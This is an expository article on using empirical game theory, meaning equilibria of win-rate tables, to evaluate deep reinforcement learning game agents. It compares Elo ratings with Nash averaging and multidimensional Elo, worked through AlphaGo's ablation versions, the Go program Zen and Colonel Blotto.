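# Using game-theoretic equilibrium analysis to evaluate deep reinforcement learning agents in competitive games

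## How a set of game-playing agents is analysed as a game

In empirical game-theoretic analysis, researchers study a complicated contest by having a limited set of strategies play one another, tabulating the results, and solving the table as a small game. In artificial intelligence, they use it to evaluate agents, which are programs that play games such as Go, poker or StarCraft II. Most strong agents today are neural networks trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which the network plays a very large number of games and a training procedure adjusts it to make the choices that led to wins more likely. Developers save copies of the network during training, and each copy counts as a separate agent because early and late copies can play quite differently.

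Many of these agents learn through self-play, in which they play against current or past copies of themselves. Self-play needs no human teacher and has carried agents well past the best human players, so games against humans no longer show which agent is stronger. Two chess programs that both win every game against grandmasters have the same perfect record, and only a match between the two can separate them. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) observed in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that developers can really only evaluate such agents against each other. An agent's score then depends on which other agents are in the comparison. Adding ten weak opponents, or one that is especially good at beating a particular agent, changes the scores even though the original agents have not changed.

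Finding out which agents do well against the other existing agents therefore takes different evidence from finding out which would do well against an opponent nobody has built yet. An agent can get a good result on one and a poor result on the other.

### Ratings on a single scale

The raw data for comparing agents is a win-rate table, which lists how often each row agent beats each column agent, counting a draw as half a win. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $p_{ij}$. Since one agent's win is the other's loss, $p_{ij} + p_{ji} = 1$. The number of pairings grows from 3 with three agents to 1,225 with fifty, which is too many to take in by eye.

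The usual way to condense it is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Each player $i$ gets a single number $r_i$, and the difference between two numbers gives a predicted win rate:

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each have a predicted win probability of 50%. A lead of 200 points raises it to about 76%, and a lead of 400 points to about 91%. After each game against player $j$, player $i$ gains $K(S - \hat{p}_{ij})$ points, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $\hat{p}_{ij}$ is the predicted probability that $i$ wins, and $K$ is a fixed step, often 16 or 32. A player therefore gains few points for an expected win and many for an upset.

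Statisticians call the same formula the Bradley–Terry model, and it is still standard. Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle run Game Arena, where language models play games against each other. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe its leaderboard in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*. They fit one Bradley–Terry strength per model across ten games, give each game equal weight, and convert the result to the Elo scale.

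Rating every player on one scale assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that whoever beats B also beats everyone B beats. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption. Suppose one agent always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. Each beats one of the others every time and loses to the other every time, so all three have the same overall record and the same Elo rating. Elo then predicts a 50% chance of winning for every pairing, although the true chance is always 0% or 100%. More games would not correct this. Balduzzi and colleagues show that fitted ratings make each agent's predicted total of wins match its actual total, and many different tables of results share the same totals.

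Even a clean order of strength is not quite enough for Elo to fit. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Under the Elo formula odds multiply, so A must beat C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. If the measured figure is 70%, A is still the strongest and C still the weakest, but no set of ratings reproduces all three results. The general condition is that for every three agents

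$$\frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ji}} \cdot \frac{p_{jk}}{p_{kj}} \cdot \frac{p_{ki}}{p_{ik}} = 1$$

A separate problem is that an agent's Elo rating rises if someone adds many copies of an opponent it beats, because the rating depends on total results. This can happen by accident in deep reinforcement learning, where a single training run may produce dozens of saved versions of an agent that play almost alike.

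### The table as a game

Game theory offers another way to use the same numbers. Suppose two people each choose an agent from the table without knowing the other's choice, and the person whose agent wins the match receives the payoff. This is called the empirical game, or in many papers the meta-game. The individual moves of Go or StarCraft are reflected only in the table's results, so each person's only decision is which agent to choose.

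A convenient payoff is the margin, $m_{ij} = p_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $p_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s win rate against agent $j$. An agent that wins 60% of its games against another has a margin of 0.1, and its opponent has a margin of −0.1. The two margins always sum to zero, so the game is zero-sum. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. This is twice the margin, and doubling every payoff leaves the solution of the game unchanged.

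A player need not settle on one agent. A mixture is a rule for choosing among agents at random with fixed probabilities; write $x_i$ for the probability of sending agent $i$. If one player uses mixture $x$ and the other uses $y$, the first player's expected payoff is

$$x^{\top} M y = \sum_{i,j} x_i \, m_{ij} \, y_j$$

where $M$ is the table of margins.

A best response to $y$ is any strategy that scores highest against it. A single agent can always be a best response, even when a good all-round strategy has to be a mixture. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is because the expected payoff is linear in the responder's own probabilities, so mixing averages the scores of the agents in the mixture and cannot exceed the best of them. Within a table, the agent with the largest average margin against $y$ is a best response.

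A Nash equilibrium is a choice of mixtures, one for each player, from which neither gains by changing only their own. Each mixture is then a best response to the other. Every zero-sum table has at least one equilibrium. Here both players choose from the same agents, so neither has a built-in advantage and the value of the game, the payoff that best play secures, is zero. An equilibrium mixture $x^*$ is then simply a mixture that no agent in the table beats on average:

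$$\max_i \, (M x^*)_i = 0$$

The support of the mixture is the set of agents it uses with nonzero probability. Each of these agents scores exactly zero against the mixture, because none can score above zero by the definition just given, and none can score below zero without pulling the mixture's average score against itself below zero, which is what that average must equal. Agents outside the support score zero or less. Ma and colleagues read the support as the set of winners, which is a natural way to name a "best" group when no single agent beats all the others.

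Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this standard. It is the amount that a best response wins from the strategy beyond the value of the game, and in a two-player zero-sum game it is zero for any equilibrium strategy. Rock-paper-scissors gives an easy case. With one point for a win, minus one for a loss and nothing for a tie, the only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and the value is 0, as in MathWorld's *Rock-Paper-Scissors*. Now take a player who picks rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. Against this player:

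- constant paper beats rock on half the games and loses to scissors on a quarter of them, for a gain of 0.25 a game;
- constant rock wins a quarter, loses a quarter and breaks even;
- constant scissors wins a quarter, loses half and ends up 0.25 down.

The best response is constant paper, and the player's exploitability is 0.25.

An equilibrium player would only break even against the same opponent. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes this trade-off in general terms. Equilibrium play has zero exploitability, but against a fixed opponent with a weakness it can forfeit up to the whole gain available to a best response. Always playing paper captures that gain but loses every game to anyone who switches to scissors. An agent can therefore meet the equilibrium standard of safety without winning the most against weak opponents.

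### A cycle of three agents

Suppose a developer has two agents, and A beats B 60% of the time. Sending A is the best choice whichever agent the other player sends, so in equilibrium both players always send A. Elo also ranks A first, about 70 points ahead. The developer then trains a third agent, C, which beats A 90% of the time and loses to B 80% of the time.

| Win rate of row against column | A | B | C |
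|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, forming a cycle. Any player who always sends the same agent loses to an opponent who knows which one it is, so the equilibrium has to be a mixture. For three agents in a cycle, each agent's weight in that mixture is proportional to the margin in the match between the other two.

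Each agent's share is based on the margin between the other two, which gives 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C. Dividing these by their total of 0.8 gives final shares of 0.375 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.125 for C.

The rule holds because every agent in the support scores zero against the mixture. Agent A wins 0.1 on average against B and loses 0.4 against C, so it breaks even only if $0.1\,x_B = 0.4\,x_C$, which makes B four times as common as C. Agent B loses 0.1 to A and wins 0.3 from C, so $0.1\,x_A = 0.3\,x_C$, which makes A three times as common as C. The ratio of A to B to C is therefore 3 : 4 : 1, which matches the answer above. As a check, A's win rate against the mixture is $0.375 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.125 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, and B's and C's win rates are also 0.5.

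B had no weight in the two-agent table and now has the largest weight, although nobody has retrained it. Its weight is large because C beats A by a wide margin, and the wider that margin, the more a player who sends A needs B to guard against C. The weights do not measure skill, since all three agents do equally well against the mixture.

Elo ratings fit the same table poorly. If every pair plays equally often, the fitted ratings put A last, about 120 points below B and 96 below C. They predict that B beats A 67% of the time, but B actually wins 40%.

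The exact weights depend on how the payoff is defined. Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds instead of the margin. This changes the weights for A, B and C to roughly 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, but the cycle and the support stay the same.

A small change in one measured win rate can also shift the weights sharply or remove an agent from the support altogether. If A's win rate against B falls from 60% towards 50% while the other results stay fixed, C's weight falls towards zero, and the weights of A and B approach 0.43 and 0.57. As soon as B has even the slightest edge over A, B beats both of the others and the equilibrium jumps to all B. The mixture's guarantee against losing is less sensitive to such changes, because a mixture that no agent beats in a slightly inaccurate table can lose only slightly in the accurate one. That guarantee is therefore more reliable than the exact weights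 in a published equilibrium.

### The table and the full game

The analysis above applies to a table with three rows. In the full game, such as Go or poker, a player may use any strategy the rules allow, including ones nobody has programmed. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, write $\Gamma$ for the full, or base, game and $\Gamma_{\downarrow X}$ for the restricted game, in which players may choose only from a set $X$ of included strategies. The empirical game is an estimate of the restricted game.

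In the example above, always sending A had an exploitability of zero while the table held only A and B, but 0.4 once C was added. A itself did not change. It had the weakness before C existed, but no agent in the table could exploit it. Likewise, none of the three agents beats the new mixture, but if a fourth agent, D, won 70% of its games against each of them, the equilibrium would then consist only of D. A policy's exploitability within a table is therefore a lower bound on its exploitability in the full game, and adding an agent to the table can only raise that bound or leave it unchanged.

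The analysis can also fail in the opposite way, by not identifying a perfect agent. For example, a table might contain only two rock-paper-scissors players, one that always plays rock and one that plays each move a third of the time. They break even against each other, so their Elo ratings are equal and every mixture of the two is an equilibrium of the table. In the full game, the player that uses all three moves has an exploitability of 0, while the other loses every game to an opponent that always plays paper. A table can distinguish two agents only if it includes an opponent that gets different results against them.

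The effect of measurement error, by contrast, can be bounded. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, proved that if every measured payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, then no player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by departing from the measured equilibrium. By their bound, a table of three agents needs about 955 games per pairing for 95% confidence that every win rate is within 0.05 of the truth. At that precision, the guarantee is only that no agent in the table beats the equilibrium mixture by more than 0.1. Games with a wider range of payoffs need far more data. In Leduc poker, a simplified six-card game in which a player can win or lose up to 13 chips, a table of three strategies per player would need 886,000 samples per entry for the same precision and confidence.

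These bounds cover only the strategies in the table. Games between A, B and C provide no information about a strategy D outside the table, however many are played. Finding out how a mixture performs in the full game requires searching that game for a best response to it.

In small games, best responses can be computed exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes doing this by linear programming, because tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' particular flaws but are exploitable themselves. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) first solves restricted games with three to fourteen strategies per side, then measures how exploitable each resulting mixed strategy is in the full game. It correctly reports this full-game exploitability as the method's error.

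Go and StarCraft II are far too large for an exact search, but researchers can train a new opponent specifically to beat the agent under test. A high win rate for that opponent proves that the agent has a weakness, while a low one is harder to interpret because a better-trained opponent might have won more often.

Researchers also calculate exploitability in more than one way, so two published figures may not be comparable even for the same game. Some add up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, a total that Garrido-Merchán lists as NashConv. Others divide that total by the number of players, as in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*.

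### Origins in the study of markets

The method is older than deep reinforcement learning and comes from work on auctions and trading. In their survey, Wellman and colleagues trace the idea of an empirical game with a limited set of strategies to Armantier and colleagues in 2000. The earliest published game model estimated by simulation that they could find is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral thesis. Walsh simulated bidding strategies for firms trying to form a supply chain and looked for approximate equilibria among them. He then joined a group at IBM that studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three rule-of-thumb strategies. In 2002 the group published the first explicit argument for equilibrium analysis of games built from simulation. Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan developed the approach over the next two decades and, early in that work, it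 became known as "empirical game-theoretic analysis". Among other settings, it was applied to the Trading Agent Competition, in which research teams entered trading programs in simulated markets. The analysis helped explain why the 2003 tournament was prone to bouts of ruinous price cutting.

In one example from the survey, three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another, and the winner of each pays its own bid. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction of what the good would add to the value of its holdings. Wellman and colleagues tried the fractions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and ran 10,000 simulations. When all three bidders use 0.3, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who switches alone to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who switches alone to 0.7 earns 28.9, so all three bidding 0.3 is an equilibrium of the payoff table. But 0.3 is the lowest fraction tested, so the table doesn't show whether 0.2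 would earn more, or whether a bidder who thought ahead to the later auctions would beat every fixed fraction.

Researchers at DeepMind later applied the method to agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, using saved networks in place of bidding rules. They also developed ways to rank agents from an equilibrium or a related calculation. Two of these are Nash averaging, which scores each agent against an equilibrium mixture, and α-Rank, which models an evolving population of agents. Some of the first agents they analysed were versions of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. They used published results of matches that these versions had played against one another and against older Go programs.

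## AlphaGo's versions and the Go program Zen

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional player at full-sized Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how it works and reports the results of a tournament in which versions of AlphaGo with different parts missing played one another and five older Go programs. Tuyls and colleagues later treated those results as an empirical game. The versions of AlphaGo fall into a clear order of strength, but the older program Zen forms a cycle with two of them.

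### The tournament

AlphaGo picks a move by looking ahead. It plays out many continuations from the current position, builds a tree of the promising ones, and makes the move it has explored most often. Three parts guide this search:

- The policy network gives each legal move a probability, so that the search can concentrate on a few moves. It learned to predict the moves of human experts from 30 million positions on an online Go server.
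- The value network estimates from a position alone who is going to win. Its training data were 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.
- Rollouts are quick simulated games played to the end. Their moves come from a much cruder predictor, which takes 2 microseconds per move where the policy network takes 3 milliseconds.

The full version averages the value network's estimate and the result of a rollout. It uses reinforcement learning only in the value network, which was trained on games played by a policy network that had improved through self-play. This policy network won more than 80% of its games against the original, but the original worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because human players consider a wider range of good moves.

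To see what each part of AlphaGo contributed, they also entered six versions that lacked one or two of its three parts, which were the policy network (P), the value network (V) and rollouts (R). The version with only the policy network did not search. Zen was one of the strongest commercial Go programs of the time. Every program had up to five seconds per move. The table below gives the percentage of games that the row program won against the column program.

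| | PVR (full) | PR | PV | VR | V | P | R | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVR (full) | – | 95 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| PR | 5 | – | 61 | 87 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| PV | 1 | 39 | – | 65 | 100 | 99 | 94 | 84 |
| VR | 0 | 13 | 35 | – | 71 | 52 | 100 | 92 |
| V | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 | – | 70 | 78 | 40 |
| P | 0 | 4 | 1 | 48 | 30 | – | 78 | 100 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 22 | 22 | – | 6 |
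| Zen | 1 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 60 | 0 | 94 | – |

Each of the seven AlphaGo versions beats every version listed below it, so they can be ranked without a cycle. Tuyls and colleagues describe this as a steady gain in strength as the developers combined more parts.

VR beats P in only 52% of games, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 67%, so its ranking above P is uncertain. If the true figure is below 50%, AlphaGo's own versions form a cycle in which VR beats V, V beats P and P beats VR. The three results also do not fit the Elo formula. Since VR beats V in 71% of games and V beats P in 70%, the formula implies that VR should beat P in about 85%, well above the top of the interval.

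### A population of agents

The definition of an equilibrium leaves open whether players who start somewhere else would ever reach it. Tuyls and colleagues study this with the replicator equation, a model from evolutionary biology. It describes a very large population in which every member plays one of the agents and meets others at random. Agents that win more than the population's average become more common, and the rest become rarer. If $x_i$ is the share of agent $i$ and $P$ is the table of win rates, the share changes at the rate

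$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\left[(Px)_i - x^{\top}Px\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is agent $i$'s average win rate against the population. The second is the average win rate of the whole population, which is always one half here because every game has one winner and one loser.

Suppose the population starts with equal shares of the full version, PR and PV. The full version's average win rate is (0.5 + 0.95 + 0.99)/3, or 0.81, while PR averages 0.39 and PV 0.30. Only the full version is above one half, so its share grows at first by 31% per unit of time while PR shrinks by 11% and PV by 20%. As it spreads, the others meet it more often and do even worse, until it makes up the whole population. A population of only PV is also a resting point, since it contains nothing else that could grow, but the full version would take over if a few copies arrived. Only the resting point where the full version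 makes up the whole population is also an equilibrium. The later method α-Rank also ranks the full version first among the seven.

When PR competes with PV and VR, it is the strongest of the three, and the population's paths towards it are visibly curved. The paths are straighter when the full version replaces PR, because it beats both rivals so heavily that the difference between them hardly matters. Tuyls and colleagues propose this curvature as a measure of strength, although they do not quantify it.

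The full version's position depends on which other programs are in the tournament. Silver and colleagues also entered a distributed AlphaGo, which ran the same program on many machines. It won 77% of its games against the single-machine version and all of its games against the other programs. When it is added to the table, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the distributed version, and the single-machine version's exploitability within the table rises from zero to 0.27. Researchers later trained opponents that defeat Go programs much stronger than the single-machine version.

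### The cycle with Zen

AlphaGo's value version beats its policy version 70% of the time. The policy version won all its games against Zen, and Zen beats the value version 60% of the time. These three programs form the only cycle among the eight in the table. Tuyls and colleagues found it by running the replicator equation on these three alone.

In a population with equal shares of the three, the policy version does best at first, with an average win rate of 0.60 against 0.53 for the value version and 0.37 for Zen. Its share grows mainly as Zen's shrinks. As Zen becomes rare, the policy version has fewer opponents it can beat, and the value version overtakes it. Zen does well once value versions dominate the population, so its share recovers and the cycle repeats. The population shares circle the equilibrium without settling on it, but their averages over a full cycle equal the equilibrium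 mixture.

Tuyls and colleagues plot this mixture without stating its weights, but the three-agent rule, which weights each program by the margin between the other two, gives them from the published win rates:

- the value version gets 0.5, from the policy version's perfect score against Zen;
- the policy version gets 0.1, from Zen's 60% against the value version;
- Zen gets 0.2, from the value version's 70% against the policy version.

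Dividing by the total of 0.8 gives 0.625 for the value version, 0.125 for the policy version and 0.25 for Zen. Someone choosing among these three programs should therefore pick the value version five times as often as the policy version.

Elo ratings can give the opposite order. The ratings that Balduzzi and colleagues fitted to the eight programs put the policy version about 63 points above the value version, because fitted ratings match total wins. If every pairing counts equally, the policy version's win rates add up to 2.61 and the value version's to 2.17. Without Zen, the totals are 1.61 and 1.77, which reverses the order. The original ratings of Silver and colleagues, which cover more opponents, also put the value version ahead, at 1655 to 1517. The Elo order of these two programs therefore depends on which other programs are included, even though their games against each other stay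 the same.

The equilibrium weights, for their part, depend on the payoff scale, and more so here than in the earlier example of three agents. In log-odds a win rate of 100% has an infinite payoff, so any calculation needs a cap. With the policy version's result against Zen capped at 99%, the three log-odds are 4.60, 0.41 and 0.85, and the same rule gives quite different weights. These are again calculations from the published win rates:

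| Payoff | Value version | Policy version | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Log-odds, capped at 99% | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Log-odds, capped at 99.9% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

As the cap approaches 100%, all the weight moves to the value version. The game results are the same in every row. The margin is the natural payoff for someone who wants to win as many games as possible, because it is the win rate minus a constant. Log-odds fit the Elo formula more neatly, but on that scale the step from 99% to 99.9% is far larger than the step from 50% to 60%.

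A more serious doubt is whether the cycle exists at all. Silver and colleagues report these matches as percentages with confidence intervals, which are consistent with Zen beating the value version 3–2, the policy version beating Zen 7–0, and the two AlphaGo versions playing about 27 games against each other. A score of 3–2 is very weak evidence that Zen is stronger than the value version. The confidence interval for the value version's true win rate against Zen runs from 12% to 77%. If the true rate is above 50%, the value version beats both of the others, so there is no cycle and the equilibrium is the value version alone. If the true rate is 12%, the policy version's equilibrium weight is about 0.35, nearly three times the figure above.

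The policy version's 7–0 result against Zen is also strange because it won only 8% of its games against Crazy Stone, another commercial program with almost the same rating in the original tournament (1929 for Crazy Stone, 1888 for Zen). The policy version may have exploited a particular flaw in Zen, but seven games are too few to say much about why it won. If Crazy Stone replaces Zen in the table, the cycle disappears, because Crazy Stone beats both the value version and the policy version.

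Tuyls and colleagues also found a cycle in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each spread 100 troops over five battlefields and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. Many Facebook users had played it, and one popular choice was to put 20 troops on every battlefield. This even spread always loses to 33, 33, 32, 1 and 1, which loses 90% of the time to 35, 35, 10, 10 and 10, which always loses to the even spread. The cycle is certain because these win rates are calculated from the rules rather than estimated from sampled games. By the three-agent rule, the equilibrium probability is about 0.29 for the even spread and 0.36 for each of the others. Among people who chose one of the three, 60% chose the even spread, and an opponent who always played 33, 33, 32, 1 and 1 would have won 74% of games against them.

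### Elo ratings with extra dimensions

Balduzzi and colleagues extended the Elo system so that it can represent cycles. They start by splitting the table of results into two parts. Write $A_{ij}$ for the log-odds that agent $i$ beats agent $j$. Each agent's rating is its average log-odds against everyone in the table, itself included:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}$$

The differences $r_i - r_j$ make up the transitive part of the table. Subtracting them from $A$ leaves the cyclic part, in which each agent's advantages and disadvantages cancel exactly. Every table can be split this way, and the split is unique.

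With the 99% cap, the ratings for the cycle with Zen are 1.25 for the policy version, 0.15 for the value version and −1.40 for Zen. The ratings alone would make the policy version a 75% favourite over the value version, but the value version wins 70% of their games. The cyclic part corrects this by giving each program an equal advantage of 1.95 over the next one in the cycle. On its own, this part is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the right choice wins 88% of the time. Adding these advantages to the differences in ratings gives the actual results.

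For a larger table, the full cyclic part needs as many numbers as the table itself. Multidimensional Elo approximates it with a few numbers per agent. In the simplest case each agent has a rating $r_i$ and two further numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the predicted win rate is

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j + a_i b_j - b_i a_j)}}$$

The two extra numbers are each agent's coordinates on a plane. The term $a_i b_j - b_i a_j$ is positive if agent $j$'s point lies anticlockwise from agent $i$'s, as seen from the centre, and it changes sign if the two agents swap places. Three agents spaced evenly around a circle therefore form a cycle in which each has an advantage over the next. If all the points coincide, the term is zero and the formula is ordinary Elo. Adding more pairs of numbers can represent more cycles.

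Balduzzi and colleagues fitted both systems to the seven AlphaGo versions and Zen. For the three programs in the cycle, the predictions were:

| | Measured | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy version beats Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen beats value version | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, while multidimensional Elo predicts the right one in all three. Across all eight programs, the error (the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and measured win rates) falls from 0.85 to 0.35. Some of this improvement was inevitable because the new formula fits three numbers per program and Elo fits only one. The measured win rates include the five games between Zen and the value version, so the comparison shows that the formula can describe this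 cycle, but not that it would predict new games between these programs equally well.

### Nash averaging

Multidimensional Elo predicts individual matches but does not say which agents are best overall. For that, Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which works as follows:

1. Convert the win rates to log-odds, giving the table $A$.
2. Treat $A$ as a zero-sum game and find its equilibrium mixtures.
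3. If there are several, take the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_i x_i \log x_i$, which is the one that spreads its weight most evenly. They prove that there is always exactly one.
4. Score each agent by its average log-odds against that mixture, $(Ax^*)_i$.

All three programs in the cycle with Zen are in the support, so they tie at zero whatever the payoff scale, even though the weights differ so much. The score ranks the agents, and the weights only determine which opponents each agent faces.

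The method's main purpose is to stop copies of an agent from distorting the ranking. In one example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 4.6, or about 99% of the time. The equilibrium gives each agent a weight of one third, and all three score zero. If an exact copy of C is added, a plain average over all four agents gives B a score of 1.15 and A a score of −1.15, because B has gained a second opponent that it beats and A a second one that it loses to. At equilibrium, C's third can be divided between the two copies in any way. The most even division gives each copy a sixth, and every agent still scores zero.

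Real training runs tend to produce near-copies rather than exact copies. Suppose the second version of C has the same results as the first against A and B but wins 51% of the games between the two. By a short calculation, the older version's weight in the equilibrium then falls from a sixth to zero. Its score falls only to about −0.01, so the two versions still look almost identical when judged by score.

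Scores do not always change so gently. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example that combines a cycle with a clear order of strength. In the cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by log-odds of 1. To this they add $\varepsilon$ times an order in which A is ahead of B by 1, B is ahead of C by 1, and A is ahead of C by 2. In the combined table A beats B by $1+\varepsilon$, B beats C by $1+\varepsilon$, and C beats A by $1-2\varepsilon$. The three-agent rule gives the equilibrium

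$$\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{3},\ \frac{1-2\varepsilon}{3},\ \frac{1+\varepsilon}{3}\right) \quad \text{for } 0 \le \varepsilon \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$ the equilibrium weights are $\tfrac12$ for A, 0 for B and $\tfrac12$ for C. Just above that point, A beats both of the others, so the equilibrium jumps to A alone and B's score falls from 0 to about −1.5. Between $\varepsilon = 0.49$ and $\varepsilon = 0.51$, C's win rate against A drops only from 50.5% to 49.5%, but B goes from joint first to last. Detecting such a small change in win rate would take many thousands of games.

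Nash averaging can also evaluate agents against tasks. One player chooses among agents, and the other tries to choose tasks on which they do badly. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to published scores for 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari video games. Under a plain average across all games, several programs scored above the human. Under Nash averaging, the human tied with the best programs because the equilibrium put its weight on games that test skills the programs lacked. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the programs of that time had not yet really surpassed humans on Atari, and that the collection of games had favoured the programs.

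### Objections and later work

Balduzzi and colleagues name three limits of Nash averaging. Its results are only as good as the data, since the agents included determine which tasks matter, and vice versa. Users lose control over the weighting, though they may have good reasons to care about a task that gets no weight. Balduzzi and colleagues also call the method "a harsh master" because it scores every agent against the hardest opposition in the table.

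AlphaGo's tournament shows how much the harshness can matter. If all eight programs are in the table, the equilibrium consists only of the full version, so each program's score depends only on its games against that version. With results capped at 99%, PR scores −2.9 and the other six all score −4.6. The ranking then puts Zen level with the rollout version, even though Zen beats it 94% of the time. A developer couldn't tell from these scores whether a weak agent is improving, and an Elo rating would serve better.

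Two papers from 2026 address some of the other difficulties. Ma and colleagues deal with the jumps by adding a penalty to the game for concentrating weight on few agents. The usual choice is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i x_i^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The equilibrium is then unique, and a small change in the payoffs moves it by at most a proportionally small amount. In the example with A, B and C, a penalty with $\lambda = 1$ gives weights of roughly 0.58, 0.09 and 0.33 at $\varepsilon = 0.49$ and 0.59, 0.08 and 0.33 at $\varepsilon = 0.51$, so the jump disappears. However, the new mixture is slightly exploitable, since A alone beats it by log-odds of about 0.12. This kind of smoothing can also bring back the problem of copies. Balduzzi and colleagues had already noted that copies of an agent affect a related smoothed equilibrium.

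The same penalty can include a cost for each agent, such as the price of running it, which gives the user back some control. Ma and colleagues also compute a separate equilibrium for each context, so an agent can be among the winners in one context but not another. They tested this on five reinforcement-learning agents driving on a simulated highway in 256 configurations, with payoffs based on three judges' preferences. The context-dependent mixtures had an average exploitability of 0.066, compared with 0.105 for a single equilibrium covering all configurations. Most of the gain seems to come from separating the contexts, since a simpler variant without their statistical correction for incomplete data reached 0.068.

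In *Nash without Numbers*, Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026) avoid having to choose a payoff scale by replacing payoffs with rankings. Each player only has to rank their choices against each possible choice of the opponent. Each ranking counts as a vote, weighted by how often the opponent makes that choice, and a voting rule elects the best response. An equilibrium is a pair of mixtures that use only elected choices. Gemp and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for several families of voting rules, including the Borda count, which gives each choice points according to its place in a ranking.

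For the cycle with Zen, margins and log-odds produce the same rankings, so choosing between them no longer affects the result. Against the value version, for instance, Zen ranks first, the value version itself second and the policy version third. Giving two points for first place, one for second and none for third turns the table into ordinary rock-paper-scissors, and the equilibrium gives each program a probability of one third. Using rankings removes the arbitrary scale, but also the information that one win was 7–0 and another 3–2. The result also depends on the voting rule, and an equilibrium can be harder to compute because some two-player contests are no longer zero-sum once votes replace payoffs.

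Gemp and colleagues tried their method on published Atari scores, grading each agent from one to four on every game. Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to an earlier learning method, was strongest even against an adversarial choice of games. Earlier work had ranked it first under nine voting rules, but that work counted every game equally.

None of these changes affects the first limit, the dependence on which agents and tasks are in the table.

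### How many games are enough

The $2\varepsilon$ bound on measurement error that Tuyls and colleagues proved takes three steps. Let $P$ be the true table, $\hat{P}$ an estimate with no entry wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, and $x$ an equilibrium mixture of $\hat{P}$. Then for any agent $i$,

$$(Px)_i \;\le\; (\hat{P}x)_i + \varepsilon \;\le\; x^{\top}\hat{P}x + \varepsilon \;\le\; x^{\top}Px + 2\varepsilon$$

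The first step holds because the error in an average of entries cannot exceed the largest error in any one entry. The second follows from the definition of an equilibrium. The third applies the first step's reasoning in the other direction.

The argument covers games in which the two players have different choices or payoffs. In a table like AlphaGo's, any mixture scores exactly one half against itself, whether the table is estimated or true, so the last step adds no error and the bound is $\varepsilon$. Balduzzi and colleagues state this tighter bound for their log-odds tables.

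By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a win rate estimated from $n$ games is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Subtracting this from 1 gives a lower bound on the chance that the win rate is accurate to within $\varepsilon$. If the matches are independent, the chance that every entry is this accurate is at least the product of the separate lower bounds. Tuyls and colleagues calculate this for PR, PV and VR, where PR is the equilibrium. With 63, 65 and 133 games for the three pairings and $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the bounds are 0.88, 0.89 and 0.99, and their product gives a confidence of 0.78. With the full version in place of PR, the pairings have 65, 106 and 91 games and the confidence is 0.85.

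This is a weak guarantee. With 78% confidence, switching from PR to another version raises the win rate by at most 0.30, or 0.15 by the tighter bound. But PR's own matches give good evidence that it beats both PV and VR, since the 95% intervals for its win rate are 52% to 69% against PV and 77% to 93% against VR. The general bound is looser because it has to hold for any table.

The bound gives almost no information about the cycle with Zen. With five games, the limit on the chance of an error is above 100% unless $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.26. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the confidence that all three entries are accurate is only about 8%.

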